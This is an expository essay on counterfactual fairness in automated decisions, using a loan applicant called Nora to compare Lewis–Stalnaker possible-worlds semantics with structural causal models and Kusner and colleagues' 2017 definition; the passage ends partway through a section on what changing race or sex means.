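# Counterfactual fairness and the context-dependence of counterfactuals

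## Counterfactual statements and why their truth depends on context

Kusner and colleagues proposed counterfactual fairness in 2017 as a criterion for judging automated decisions about people. It applies to classifiers, programs that take facts about a person and return a decision, such as whether to approve a loan, or a score, such as an estimated chance of repayment. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) defines an algorithm as counterfactually fair if it gives the same output for a person as they are and as they would have been with a different protected attribute. Protected attributes are characteristics, such as race and sex, on which the decision ought not to depend.

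Applying the criterion means answering a question about something that never happened. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, describe an applicant called Nora, who earns $40,000 a year. An algorithmic system denies her mortgage application, but would have approved it if she had earned $60,000. Would the bank have refused her if she had been a man? Suppose the system looks only at income and approves anyone who earns at least $60,000. If the imagined male Nora has the real Nora's salary, the bank refuses him too. If he earns what a man with her schooling would have earned in her line of work, say $62,000, the bank approves him. The classifier and the facts about the real Nora are the same in both cases, but the answer depends on how much of her life we hold fixed when we imagine her as a man.

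Kasirzadeh and Smart find that both prominent methods for evaluating counterfactual statements begin with a choice of which facts to keep. The evaluator then changes the supposed fact and traces the consequences. The choice of facts can alter which fairness criterion an auditor is applying. According to *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)*, if an auditor flips the entry for gender and ignores its connections with the other entries, counterfactual fairness becomes indistinguishable from individual fairness, the requirement that a classifier treat similar individuals similarly.

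### The match and the catapults

A counterfactual conditional is a statement of the form "if A had been the case, C would have been the case", where A is the antecedent and C the consequent. In 1947 the philosopher Nelson Goodman observed that such statements rest on background facts that are very hard to list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019, revised August 2025) explains the problem with a match that is never struck. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" seems true. Yet a struck match lights only if there is oxygen in the room, the match is dry, the wind is low, the friction is sufficient and the laws of physics hold, and this list of conditions has no obvious end.

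We cannot avoid listing which facts to hold fixed by keeping every actual fact except that the match went unstruck, because those facts include that the match did not light and that the room was dark. Goodman proposed keeping only the facts that are "cotenable" with the striking. Logical compatibility is too weak a test of cotenability, since a match can be struck and stay unlit without contradiction. Defining cotenable facts as those that would still have obtained had someone struck the match is circular, because that definition itself uses a counterfactual.

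Anyone deciding which facts about Nora to hold fixed while imagining her as a man runs into the same circularity. Her salary, her years with one employer and the bank's refusal letter are all actual facts, and each is logically compatible with her being a man. If we keep the letter, then trivially the bank still refuses her. A more sensible rule is to keep whatever her sex did not influence. Kasirzadeh and Smart ask how anyone is to know what that covers. Their question is fair because "what her sex did not influence" comes very close to "what would have been the same had she been a man".

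Most theorists look to context for a way out. W. V. Quine gave the standard illustration in 1960, adapting an example of Goodman's about Julius Caesar and the Korean War:

- If Caesar had been in command, he would have used the atom bomb.
- If Caesar had been in command, he would have used catapults.

A speaker who wants to bring out Caesar's brutality holds fixed his temperament and the arsenal of the 1950s, and supposes that he knows about modern weapons. Someone discussing Caesar's choice of weaponry holds fixed what he knew about war and leaves out the modern arsenal. According to Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, it is right to say either counterfactual, but not both together. Quine was more skeptical, according to Rieger (2017) in *Was Quine right about subjunctive conditionals?*. He thought that a listener can only guess from the speaker's purpose which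 traits of the real world to preserve, and he gave the counterfactual no place in a strict language for science.

### Truth at the closest possible worlds

Robert Stalnaker in 1968 and David Lewis in 1973 turned this loose talk of keeping and dropping facts into a truth condition. Both used possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been, and ordered them by closeness to the actual world. Write A > C for "if A had been the case, C would have been the case". Stalnaker's condition relies on a selection function f, which picks out the single closest world to w in which A is true:

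A > C is true at w if and only if C is true at f(A, w).

Lewis doubted that there is always exactly one closest world. On his condition, A > C is true at w if some world where A and C are both true is closer to w than any world where A is true and C is false. With x ≺ y for "x is closer to w than y is", this becomes:

The counterfactual A > C ("if A were true, C would be true") is true at a world w if and only if some world where A and C are both true is closer to w than every world where A is true and C is false.

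Both philosophers also count the statement as vacuously true if A is impossible. If there is always a set of closest A-worlds, Lewis's condition reduces to C being true at all of them.

Let M stand for "Nora is a man" and R for "the bank refuses the loan", so that M > R means "if Nora were a man, the bank would refuse the loan". In world u, she is a man earning $40,000, and the bank refuses. In world v, she is a man earning $62,000, and the bank approves. M > R is true if u is closer to the actual world and false if v is closer. The formula is the same either way, so its truth depends on how the worlds are ordered by closeness.

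The two accounts differ over ties in closeness. If the composers Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, they might both have been French or both Italian, and nothing favours either possibility. Lewis counts "they would both have been French" and "they would both have been Italian" as false, while Stalnaker, in later work, counts them as indeterminate. If u and v tie in closeness, then on both accounts the bank cannot truthfully say that it would have refused Nora anyway, and she cannot truthfully say that it would have approved her.

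Adding detail to a counterfactual's antecedent can also reverse the outcome. When v is the closer world, "had Nora been a man, the bank would have approved" and "had Nora been a man earning $40,000, the bank would have refused" are both true. The bank therefore can't refute the first statement by proving the second.

The semantics rules out some combinations of judgments. If A > C is true, then for any further fact B, either (A ∧ B) > C or (A ∧ ¬B) > C must also be true. *Fairness Interventions in Classification* (2024) applies this rule to a statement about a classifier and a person imagined in the 29–37 age group. On the judgments that go with one fairness method, FairDream, the plain statement is true, but it becomes false whether we add to the supposition that the person's income is above $50,000 or that it is below. No single ordering of worlds permits all three judgments. The plain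 statement is true only on a reading where the person's income changes with their age. This is similar to backtracking, where one supposes different earlier conditions to account for the change. The other two statements are judged false on a reading that keeps the person's actual income fixed.

### Lewis's default ranking

To apply the truth condition, we need to specify what makes one possible world closer to the actual world than another. In 1973, Lewis first proposed ordinary overall resemblance, and Kit Fine produced a counterexample two years later. The statement "Had Nixon pressed the nuclear button, a holocaust would have followed" is true, or at least easy to imagine true. But a world in which Nixon presses the button and a small fault stops the missiles resembles the actual world far more than a devastated world does, so the statement would be false under Lewis's proposal.

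Lewis replied in 1979 by working backwards from the verdict. He assumed deterministic laws and a button in perfect working order, and asked which world must count as closest for the statement to be true. It is a world that matches ours exactly until shortly before the button-pressing, when a "tiny miracle" takes place: a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, against the laws of our world. After that everything follows those laws and the missiles fly. This world has to beat several rivals. One contains no miracle at all, but under determinism it must then differ from ours through the whole of its past. Another adds one more tiny miracle, which stops the signal and leaves behind fingerprints, a warm wire and a trembling president. In yet another, an enormous miracle wipes away every trace that Nixon pressed anything. To put the worlds in the right order Lewis adopted these priorities:

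1. Above all, avoid big, widespread and varied violations of the laws of nature.
2. Next, maximise the region of space and time in which particular facts match perfectly.
3. Next, avoid even small, local, simple violations of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity of particular facts, even in matters of great concern to us.

He offered the ranking as a default for ordinary contexts, and special contexts can override it. Kroedel and Huber (2013) add in *Counterfactual Dependence and Arrow* that the ranking seems most likely to succeed for suppositions about specific events, like the one about Nixon, and that it is far from clear how it extends to suppositions such as "if kangaroos had no tails".

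"Had Nora been a man" resembles the kangaroo example more than the Nixon example, because it doesn't specify when history departs from its actual course. A departure at conception takes only a tiny miracle, after which the laws produce a different childhood, career and probably salary. A departure on the morning of the application preserves decades of perfect match with actual history, but changing only Nora's body, her papers and everyone's memories of her would take a widespread and varied miracle. Since avoiding such miracles comes first, Lewis's default ranking favours the early departure, and it gives little or no weight to keeping her salary at $40,000. A bank that compares Nora with a man who has an identical file is therefore not using that default. It may well have a good reason for its choice, but the reason has to come from the purpose of the inquiry.

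The ranking also gives unclear results when chance is involved. In an example from Sidney Morgenbesser, someone offers you a bet on heads, you decline, and the coin lands heads. "If you had bet heads, you would have won" sounds right, but it assumes the coin would still have landed heads, even though the toss came after the supposed change. Lewis admitted that such cases come out differently from others and that he did not know why. If Nora kept her job through a round of layoffs by chance, his priorities don't clearly determine whether she would also have kept it if she had been male.

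### The defence of vague similarity

Lewis accepted that the ranking left some vagueness, and he did not regard this as a defect. He remarks on the first page of his 1973 book that "Counterfactuals are notoriously vague," and in 1979 he wrote of the extreme vagueness of his truth condition, "I count that a virtue." He argued in the book that a correct account of a vague kind of sentence should either be vague in the same way or depend on something that each occasion of speech fixes only within rough limits. Comparative similarity is a familiar notion that varies in this way. Whether Seattle resembles San Francisco more closely than it resembles Los Angeles depends on how much weight one gives to architecture, climate, politics and so on, yet people still compare cities.

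More importantly for anyone who has to reach a verdict, Lewis also held that many counterfactuals have the same truth value under every permissible way of making similarity precise, meaning every way that fits the context and normal usage. He conceded that some others are too vague for serious discourse. Kasirzadeh and Smart suspect that statements about race and sex have this problem. They accept that people can sometimes agree on how to order worlds that differ in natural features, but they see no neutral standpoint from which to order worlds that differ in social categories.

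Rieger presses the objection against counterfactuals in general. He argues that our agreement about them, where it exists, might reflect shared prejudice, and that Lewis fitted his priorities to our judgments without arguing for them independently. Stalnaker had answered an earlier version of this objection. J. L. Mackie had pointed out that "If this wet match had been struck, it would not have lit" is true if the match stays wet and false if a careful striker would have dried it first. Stalnaker replied that the sentence can express either of two propositions, that context determines which one the speaker has put forward, and that this proposition can be determinately true or false. Rieger finds this reply insufficient because a speaker can replace "I am now hungry" with a sentence that specifies the person and the time, whereas what a counterfactual keeps fixed may be too complicated to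 write out.

Rieger's worry was that nobody could even state what stays the same and what changes. That seems right for possible worlds in general. It has less force against a question about a classifier, because a classifier's input is a finite record, and an auditor can state for each entry whether it stays or changes, although stating the choice does not justify it.

Combining several respects of similarity into one ranking raises a more technical problem. Suppose that one imagined man resembles Nora most in income, another in occupation and a third in credit history. Kroedel and Huber, like Michael Morreau working independently, apply Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about combining voters' preferences. When there are at least three worlds to compare, no rule for combining the separate rankings can meet four plausible conditions. The rule should respect unanimity, compare any two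 worlds without reference to others, handle every combination of rankings, and let no single respect always prevail. Kroedel and Huber avoid the problem by measuring how similar worlds are in each respect instead of only ranking them. An auditor who speaks of "a comparable man" relies on such measurements, even if no one has written them down.

### The debate since Lewis

According to the 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the Stalnaker–Lewis approach is arguably still the most popular among philosophers, though it has serious competition. Strict analyses require the consequent to hold in every accessible world where the antecedent holds, and the conversation determines which worlds are accessible. Premise semantics, prominent among linguists, adds premises to the antecedent, supplied largely by context. Interventionist accounts evaluate counterfactuals using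 a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each fact as a function of its causes. Most accounts give context some role, but none has a generally accepted rule for how context plays that role.

Some philosophers want to drop similarity altogether. In *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* (2025), Hájek argued that any account that considers only the closest worlds makes implausibly specific counterfactuals true. If closeness to a person's actual height counts towards similarity, then "if I were at least seven feet tall, I would be exactly seven feet tall" comes out true. By the same reasoning, it would be true that if Nora had earned at least $60,000, she would have earned exactly $60,000. Similarity accounts also have trouble with chance, because no ordering of worlds should make it true that an untossed fair coin would have landed heads if tossed. Hájek proposes replacing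 similarity with conditional chance, which is roughly how probable the consequent was, given the antecedent, shortly before it was settled that the antecedent was false.

Hájek also argues that most ordinary counterfactuals are false, because modern physics nearly always leaves some tiny chance of a bizarre outcome. Karen Lewis replies that ordinary contexts exclude such possibilities as irrelevant. Alexander Kocurek thinks the argument shows at most that the statements are unsettled. Much of this dispute need not concern an auditor, since a claim about Nora can have a chance as its consequent, such as "had she been a man, the probability of approval would have been 60 percent." Kusner and colleagues' definition likewise compares probabilities. Conditional chance still requires a choice of context, however, because "shortly before" has a clear meaning for a coin toss but a much less clear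 one for the supposition that Nora was a man.

### Context-dependence, vagueness and underdetermination by data

Lewis used "vagueness" for nearly everything a counterfactual leaves open, and Kasirzadeh and Smart also discuss vagueness together with the variety of possible orderings. Someone checking a classifier would do better to separate three things, because each requires a different response.

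Context-dependence means that the same counterfactual can be true in one conversation or inquiry and false in another, because each holds different facts fixed. For example, "Had Nora been a man, the bank would have refused her" is true in an inquiry that keeps her salary the same and false in one that changes it to what she would have earned as a man. People in the two inquiries need not disagree about anything, since they are asking different questions, and they can resolve the confusion by stating which question they mean.

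Vagueness can remain even when everyone agrees that the salary should follow a man's career. It may still be unsettled whether the relevant careers end at $59,000, below the bank's threshold, or at $61,000, above it, and finding more documents would not settle it. One can then ask whether the verdict is the same for every reasonable way of drawing the line.

Underdetermination by data means that several models fit all the data equally well but answer the counterfactual question differently. Two models of how sex affects pay might match every record the bank holds, yet one predicts that Nora would earn $57,000 if she were male and the other predicts $63,000. The question may be precise, but the records cannot show which model is right, and more records of the same kind may not help.

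A single disputed verdict can involve all three. When a bank and its critic disagree about Nora, they may have different comparisons in mind, share a vague comparison, or share a precise one but use different models of the labour market. They can't resolve the first kind of disagreement by collecting more data, or the last by agreeing on what their words mean.

### What a fixed context settles

Although the truth of a counterfactual depends on context, it is not a matter of taste. Whether "It is raining" is true depends on the place, but a person standing in a given street can still be wrong about it. Lewis himself thought that many counterfactuals about how the future depends on the present are "as unquestionably true as counterfactuals ever get". In an inquiry that keeps the rest of Nora's file the same, "the bank would have refused her had she been a man" is plainly true of a system that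 reads only income, and anyone can check it by changing the entry for sex and running the classifier again. In an inquiry that lets her salary vary too, the same sentence is plainly false if every defensible estimate of the male Nora's salary lies between $61,000 and $70,000.

Some verdicts also hold in more than one context. Suppose a bank approves a loan for a woman who earns $95,000, and we ask whether it would have done so if she had been a man. If we keep her salary fixed, the imagined man earns $95,000 and gets the loan. If we base his salary on men's careers in her field, he may earn somewhat more or less, but he still gets the loan as long as he earns more than $60,000. The context still determines which salary we imagine, but it doesn't change the verdict in her case.

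The context also has to stay the same throughout an argument. Suppose a bank concedes that Nora would have earned $62,000 as a man, then points out that it would have refused a man with her file, and concludes that her sex made no difference to the outcome. Each premise may be true in a suitable context, but the first lets her salary change and the second keeps it at $40,000. The conclusion does not follow because the premises rely on different contexts.

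## Computing the counterfactual with a structural causal model

We don't yet have a way to decide whether a male Nora would earn $40,000 or $62,000. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, calculate such figures from the equations of a structural causal model. An auditor can use such a model to work out what the imagined person's file would contain and then run the classifier on it.

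### The model and the three steps

A structural causal model has three parts, written (U, V, F):

- U is the set of unobserved background variables, which nothing in the model causes.
- V is the set of observable variables, such as sex, schooling and salary.
- F is a set of equations, one for each observable variable. Each has the form Vᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, Uᵢ), where paᵢ stands for the direct causes of Vᵢ within the model and Uᵢ for the background variables that affect it.

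A probability distribution over U yields a distribution over everything else. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, count the distribution over U as a fourth part of the model and use the background variables to represent individual members of the population, such as patients, students or customers. On that view, a particular setting of U represents Nora, and the equations produce the rest of her file from it.

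The model's causal graph has an arrow from each cause to each of its effects. Kusner and colleagues assume that the graph has no loops. A variable's descendants are the variables we can reach from it by following arrows.

An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a chosen value and leaves the other equations as they are. To find out what would have happened to a particular person, we combine an intervention with what we know about that person, in three steps:

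1. **Abduction.** Use the person's actual record to work out their background variables, or a probability distribution over them if the record leaves them uncertain.
2. **Action.** Replace the equation for the variable in question with the alternative value.
3. **Prediction.** Solve the modified equations, using the background variables from the first step.

*Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) compares the steps to explaining the past, bending the course of history slightly, and predicting the future from there. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) gives a small example with the equations X = U₁, Y = X + U₂ and Z = X + Y + U₃, where the background variables are independent standard normals. We observe X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, and want to know what Z would have been if Y had been 3. Abduction gives U₁ = 1, U₂ = 1 and U₃ = −1. We then replace the equation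 for Y with Y = 3. X stays at 1, because Y does not affect it, and Z becomes 1 + 3 − 1 = 3.

We would get a different number by looking up other cases in which Y happens to be 3. Z averages 4.5 in those cases, because a high Y tends to go with a high X, which also raises Z. If we skipped abduction, the step that makes the answer specific to the case we observed, and set Y to 3 for the whole population, Z would average 3 but vary widely from case to case.

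### The 2017 definition and its lemma

Let A be the protected attribute, X the person's other observable features, and Ŷ the output of the predictor. Write Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) for the output that a person with background U would get after an intervention setting A to a′. Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair if, for every record (x, a), every output y and every value a′ that A can take:

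P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Both sides start from the same actual record, so they use the same information about U. The left side describes the output with the person's actual attribute, and the right side describes it with the attribute changed and everything downstream of it recalculated.

The definition compares probabilities, so it allows some randomness. A bank that tosses a fresh coin for every application satisfies it because every applicant has a one-half chance of approval whatever their sex, even though the actual and counterfactual tosses might land differently. Kusner and colleagues considered a stricter version that requires the actual and counterfactual outputs to match with probability one. They preferred the weaker version, partly because they were unsure whether independent randomness of this kind is unfair.

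They also prove a lemma that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it is a function only of variables that are not descendants of A. This is the simplest way to satisfy the definition. The proof follows from the three steps. Changing A's equation can alter only A and its descendants, so all other variables keep their values, and so does anything we compute from them. The background variables U are never descendants of A, so any function of U alone is counterfactually fair.

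The lemma has the odd consequence that a lender could use the race of an applicant's mother and still satisfy counterfactual fairness, because her race is a cause of the applicant's race and not an effect of it. Kusner and colleagues reply that the problem is the list of protected attributes, which should then also include the mother's race.

*A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* adapts the idea to classifiers whose inputs an auditor cannot change. Its method drops every feature that the protected attribute affects and runs the classifier on the rest. In one example, a married man with a doctorate has a 60 percent chance of a loan. To check what would have happened if he had been divorced, the method discards his income and work experience, which depend on marital status in the assumed graph, and keeps his sex, test score and degree. This avoids estimating a counterfactual income,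 but the counterfactual prediction then uses less information than the original one.

### Two rules and one applicant

Here is a made-up model simple enough to work through by hand. Applicants belong to group 0 or group 1, and A records which. Their background variable U follows a standard normal distribution and is independent of A. Each applicant has a score:

X = A + U

Members of group 1 therefore score one point higher on average. A lender is considering two rules. The blind rule does not use A and accepts an applicant if X is greater than 1. The adjusted rule subtracts the group difference and accepts an applicant if X − A is greater than 0.

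Suppose an applicant from group 0 has a score of 0.6. Abduction gives U = 0.6 − 0 = 0.6. We set A to 1, and the equation for the score gives 1 + 0.6 = 1.6.

| Rule | Actual record (A = 0, X = 0.6) | Counterfactual record (A = 1, X = 1.6) | Same decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind: accept if X > 1 | Reject | Accept | No |
| Adjusted: accept if X − A > 0 | Accept | Accept | Yes |

The blind rule fails for this applicant and, in this model, for everyone whose U lies between 0 and 1, about 34 percent of each group. The adjusted rule passes for everyone. It uses the score X, which is a descendant of A, but X − A equals U, so the lemma applies.

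Our adjusted rule has to use group membership to be fair, and Kusner and colleagues prove a similar result for car insurance. They imagine that aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars, and that members of one racial group also like red cars but drive no more aggressively than others. Let the preference for red cars be X = αA + βU and the accident rate Y = γU, where A is race and U is aggressiveness. If the insurer fits a linear regression of accidents on X alone, its predictions change whenever A changes. If it includes both X and A, the regression yields (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A, which equals γU and does not depend on race. With α = β = 1, this is γ(X − A), a multiple of the quantity in our adjusted rule.

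Including A does not always work, however. In another of their examples, a university predicts how well its students will do after graduation, and discrimination affects that success directly. A regression on X and A also learns the effect of the discrimination, so its predictions are not counterfactually fair.

The adjusted rule accepts half of each group, so it also satisfies demographic parity, which requires that each group receive favourable decisions at the same rate. The blind rule accepts about 16 percent of group 0 and 50 percent of group 1. Any rule that depends only on U satisfies parity in this model, because U is independent of A. But a rule can satisfy parity without being counterfactually fair. Suppose the lender accepts members of group 0 with scores above 0 and members of group 1 with scores below 1. Half of each group is accepted, yet every applicant would have received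 the opposite decision in the other group.

This is why Kusner and colleagues reject the weaker requirement that changing A should not change the average decision. That requirement allows strong discrimination against half the population if it is offset by equally strong discrimination in favour of the other half. They write that insisting no such cancelling happens is "just a counterfactual claim in disguise".

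The definition also doesn't require equal treatment of people with equal scores. An applicant from group 1 who scores 0.6 has U = −0.4, and the adjusted rule rejects that applicant while accepting the one from group 0 with the same score. The two applicants have different backgrounds, and the definition compares each only with how the same person would have been in the other group.

Pearl illustrates a related distinction with a pair of sentences. We evaluate "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" by keeping Kennedy's death as evidence and revising our view of who was responsible. We evaluate "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" by rerunning history without Oswald's shot and leaving open whether Kennedy dies. Similarly, if the lender's file is wrong and our applicant in fact belongs to group 1, her U is −0.4. But if she had belonged to group 1, her score would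 have been 1.6.

### What the auditor knows and what the auditor assumes

Anyone with access to the classifier can check both columns of decisions in the table without any knowledge of causes. For example, the auditor can enter the record (1, 1.6) and see that the blind rule accepts it.

The figure of 1.6 depends on the assumption that group membership adds exactly one point to each person's score and does not change U. Score records can show that the group averages differ by one point and that the scores have the same spread in both groups, but not that this applicant would have gained one point. A second set of equations fits the same records but gives her a different counterfactual score. The blind rule would still fail for her if the correct score were 1.1, but it would pass if the score were 0.9.

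Experiments do not generally remove this problem. Pearl gives the example of patients who took a treatment and recovered. An experiment cannot directly reveal what fraction would have failed to recover without the treatment, because nobody can test the same patient both ways. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method, describing the untestable parts of a model as "conjectures formulated according to the best of our knowledge". An audit can therefore show only that a classifier is counterfactually fair relative to a particular model, and the audit report ought to name that model.

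### The law school study

In 2017 Kusner and colleagues tried out their method on data from a survey by the Law School Admission Council, covering 21,790 students at 163 law schools in the United States. For each student they had an entrance exam score (LSAT), earlier college grades and first-year law school grades. They wanted to predict the first-year grades without letting race or sex influence the prediction. They distinguished three levels of assumption, from weakest to strongest:

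1. Use only observed features that are not descendants of the protected attributes. This requires knowing roughly what causes what, and nothing more.
2. Postulate hidden background variables that influence the observed features with some randomness, and predict from those.
3. Postulate fully deterministic equations, such as a feature that equals a function of its causes plus an error term, and predict from the error terms.

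The first level could not be used here, since they believed that race and sex affect all the grades and exam scores. At the second level, they assumed that race, sex and a hidden variable, "knowledge", influence all three results, and that knowledge is independent of race and sex. They estimated each student's knowledge and predicted first-year grades from it. At the third level, they predicted each student's exam score and college grades from race and sex alone, subtracted these predictions from the actual values, and used the remainders to predict first-year grades.

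They compared these two fair predictors with two ordinary ones. The errors are root-mean-square errors, so lower is better.

| Predictor | Inputs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Exam score, college grades, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | Exam score and college grades | 0.894 |
| Fair, level 2 | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair, level 3 | Remainders of exam score and college grades | 0.918 |

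On real students' grades, the fair predictors had errors about 5 and 6 percent larger than the full predictor's, a modest loss of accuracy.

Kusner and colleagues tested the fairness of the two ordinary predictors by assuming that their own level 2 model was true. They fitted it to the data, used it to generate students' results with their actual race and sex and with one of the two altered, and compared the predictions. The full predictor's output shifted when they altered race but hardly at all when they altered sex, and the unaware predictor showed a similar pattern with smaller shifts. They traced the result for sex to the fitted model, in which sex has very little effect on grades or exam scores. The test could not have detected any effect of sex on grades or scores that the model leaves out.

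Kusner and colleagues defend this design by arguing that machine learning researchers usually assess causal methods through simulations that assume the right kind of model. That reasonably justifies testing how an algorithm behaves on finite data, but it doesn't establish that the full predictor would have made a different prediction for any actual student. Even their own two fair predictors rely on different equations. In the level 2 model, race multiplies the expected exam score, whereas the level 3 method subtracts a fixed amount for each group. The level 3 predictor would therefore not in general pass a test that assumed the level 2 model.

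"Counterfactual Fairness" also applies a model to 38,609 records of men whom New York police stopped in 2014. The model explains arrests, searches and the use of force by race and a single hidden factor labelled "Criminality". The paper uses it to compute who would have been arrested if everyone had been white. It presents the model as an illustration and explicitly does not claim a solid theoretical basis for it. The same computation can be carried out whether or not the model is well founded.

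### Pearl's case for equations over similarity

Lewis had to rank possible worlds by their similarity to ours, allowing tiny miracles and setting priorities among kinds of difference, to get the right verdict about what would have happened if Nixon had pressed the nuclear button. Pearl claims that structural counterfactuals rest directly on the world's mechanisms and need no prior notion of similarity. He replaces Lewis's "elusive 'miracles'" with "principled mini-surgeries", meaning interventions.

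A structural causal model of this case has three variables: whether Nixon presses the button, whether the wiring works, and whether the missiles fly. The missiles fly if he presses and the wiring works. In fact, the wiring works and he doesn't press. If we intervene to make him press, the wiring still works because pressing does not affect it, so the missiles fly. This rules out Fine's rival scenario, in which a fault stops the signal. As Pearl points out, disconnecting the switch is not part of the minimal change needed to get the button pressed.

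This is simpler because we don't have to decide whether a world with a second small miracle resembles ours more than a devastated one does. Pearl allows that we can still interpret the procedure afterwards in terms of a similarity ordering. He shows that the three steps match imaging, in which each world's probability moves to the most similar worlds where the antecedent is true. They match only if worlds with the same history count as equally similar and receive probability in proportion to how likely they were beforehand.

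Equations may not escape the circularity Goodman found. The equation X = A + U specifies what the score would be for each value of A, which is already counterfactual information. Briggs (2012), in *Interventionist counterfactuals*, quotes the philosopher Ned Hall's similar view that causal models selectively represent parts of "an antecedently understood counterfactual structure". If Hall is right, we cannot learn from the model alone how Nora's salary would have changed, because whoever wrote the salary equation already had to have a view on that.

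### How the two semantics relate

David Galles and Pearl argued in 1998 that causal models without loops place no restrictions on counterfactuals beyond those in Lewis's theory. Halpern (2011), in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, found their argument faulty but proved a corrected version of the claim. Every loop-free causal model has an ordering of worlds by closeness that makes the same counterfactuals true, and every ordering of a certain restricted kind has a matching causal model.

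In Halpern's forest fire example, lightning strikes, an arsonist drops a match, and the forest burns. Would it have burned without the match? If either cause is enough to start a fire, the closest world without the match is one where lightning strikes and the forest burns. If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both, the closest such world is one where lightning strikes and nothing burns. The actual facts are the same in both models, but the equations for the fire differ, so a different world counts as closest in each.

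The same translation works for our applicant. Judged by her file alone, a member of group 1 with a score of 0.6 resembles her more than one with a score of 1.6. Under the equation X = A + U, however, the one with a score of 1.6 is closer, because that imagined applicant shares her background value U. By Halpern's result, then, a loop-free model still relies on closeness, and its equations determine which world is closest.

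Lewis's theory permits some orderings that no loop-free model can match. Suppose that if Nora were a man, her job title and salary would stay the same. Suppose also that if she were a man with a higher title, she would have a higher salary, and that if she were a man with a higher salary, she would have a higher title. These can all be true together in Lewis's semantics, but not in a loop-free model, because title and salary can't each affect the other.

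Causal models with loops can also produce counterfactuals that no Lewis-style closeness ordering can reproduce. Halpern describes three variables, all actually 0, arranged in a circle. Setting any one to 1 makes the next one 1 and leaves the remaining one at 0. Suppose a closeness ordering could reproduce this, and that the first variable is 1 in a closest world where at least one of the three is 1. This is also a closest world where the first is 1, so the second must be 1 there and the third must be 0. But it is also a closest world where the second is 1, so the third must be 1, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning applies if we start with either of the other variables. Halpern knew of no interesting real situation with this structure, and Kusner and colleagues' definition assumes a loop-free graph, so the case matters little for fairness audits.

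A more practical difference is that the standard causal semantics has no obvious way to evaluate antecedents containing "or". This causes no trouble if a protected attribute has only two values. With more than two, "if Nora had been of another race" means that she would have been of one of several other races, but the three steps need a single value to put in the equation. The 2017 definition avoids the problem by requiring the same output distribution for each alternative value separately.

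Briggs extended the causal semantics to cover complex sentences and found that the resulting logic differs from any that Lewis considered. One difference is that replacing an antecedent with a logically equivalent one can change whether a counterfactual is true. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the same may hold in ordinary judgment. A light is on when two switches are both up or both down, and both are now up. People tend to agree that the light would be off if either switch were down, but not that it would be off if the switches were not both up. The two antecedents are logically equivalent, so a similarity ordering has to treat them alike.

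Modus ponens also fails in Briggs's logic. This is the rule that lets us infer C from A together with "if A, then C". The failures arise when C is itself a conditional, and our applicant provides one:

- Her score is 0.6.
- If her score were 0.6, then if she belonged to group 1, her score would be 0.6.
- So if she belonged to group 1, her score would be 0.6.

Both premises are true in the model, but the conclusion is false, since her score would be 1.6. In the second premise we intervene on the score first, which removes the equation connecting it to her group, even though we set it to the value it already has. The bank made much the same mistake when it argued from Nora's actual file to what would have happened if she had been a man.

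*Interventionist counterfactuals and the nearness of worlds* traces the failure to a conflict with the usual view of closeness, in which the actual world is always among the closest to itself, and explores giving up that view for another interpretation. Baltag (2023) still described the relationship between interventions and Lewis–Stalnaker conditionals as "murky". But Halpern's proof settles the relationship for the statements an auditor needs, which are plain statements about a single intervention in a loop-free model.

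### Whether a model removes context-dependence

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, a causal model entails the truth value or probability of counterfactual claims about the system. Context affects the result through our choice of what to put into the model and which counterfactual to evaluate with it. Once we have fixed the equations, the record and the intervention, context can't change the result any further.

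Suppose salary is $40,000, plus $22,000 for men, plus a background amount, which is zero for Nora. If we intervene on sex alone, her salary becomes $62,000 and the bank approves her. If we intervene on sex and also set her salary to $40,000, the bank refuses her. Both answers follow from the same model, and they don't conflict because they result from different interventions. Kusner and colleagues' 2017 definition uses the first intervention. They chose a context in which everything downstream of the protected attribute changes with it, and an auditor who applies their definition adopts that choice.

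We also have to choose how to read "had been". With an intervention, we keep the background variables and change an equation, whereas with backtracking we keep all the equations and change the background variables. In the example from von Kügelgen and colleagues, Z would have been 3 if we had intervened to set Y to 3, but 4 if Y had been 3 because X was higher. They regard the two readings as suited to different tasks, so the equations alone do not determine which one an auditor should use.

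An auditor can also get the $40,000 figure by leaving the arrow from sex to salary out of the model. Intervening on sex then doesn't change the salary, and the bank refuses the imagined man, just as it does when we set his salary by hand. But an auditor who leaves out the arrow assumes that sex has no effect on pay, which may be false. Setting the salary by hand doesn't require that assumption, because it only specifies which comparison the auditor wants to make. Both audits would give the same result for Nora, and a reader could tell them apart only by looking at the equations.

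## Specifying the change: what a different race or sex means

The 2017 definition changes the protected attribute by putting a new value into one equation, but the notation A ← a′ doesn't specify what event in a person's life the new value stands for. Kasirzadeh and Smart also use Nora in a statement about race: "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied the loan." The "if" clause has at least four possible readings.

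| Reading | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Different ancestry from birth | Her genes and parentage, and with them her looks, probably her name, and whatever in her childhood and career depended on being Latina | Only what her ancestry did not influence, such as the bank's rules |
| Different upbringing | The family, neighbourhood and schools she grew up in, and so probably her speech, education and salary | Her genes and most of her looks |
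| Different appearance | How she looks on the day she applies, and how people who meet her respond | Her history and her file |
| Different name on the form | One entry, and whatever the reader infers from it | Her looks, her history and the rest of her file |

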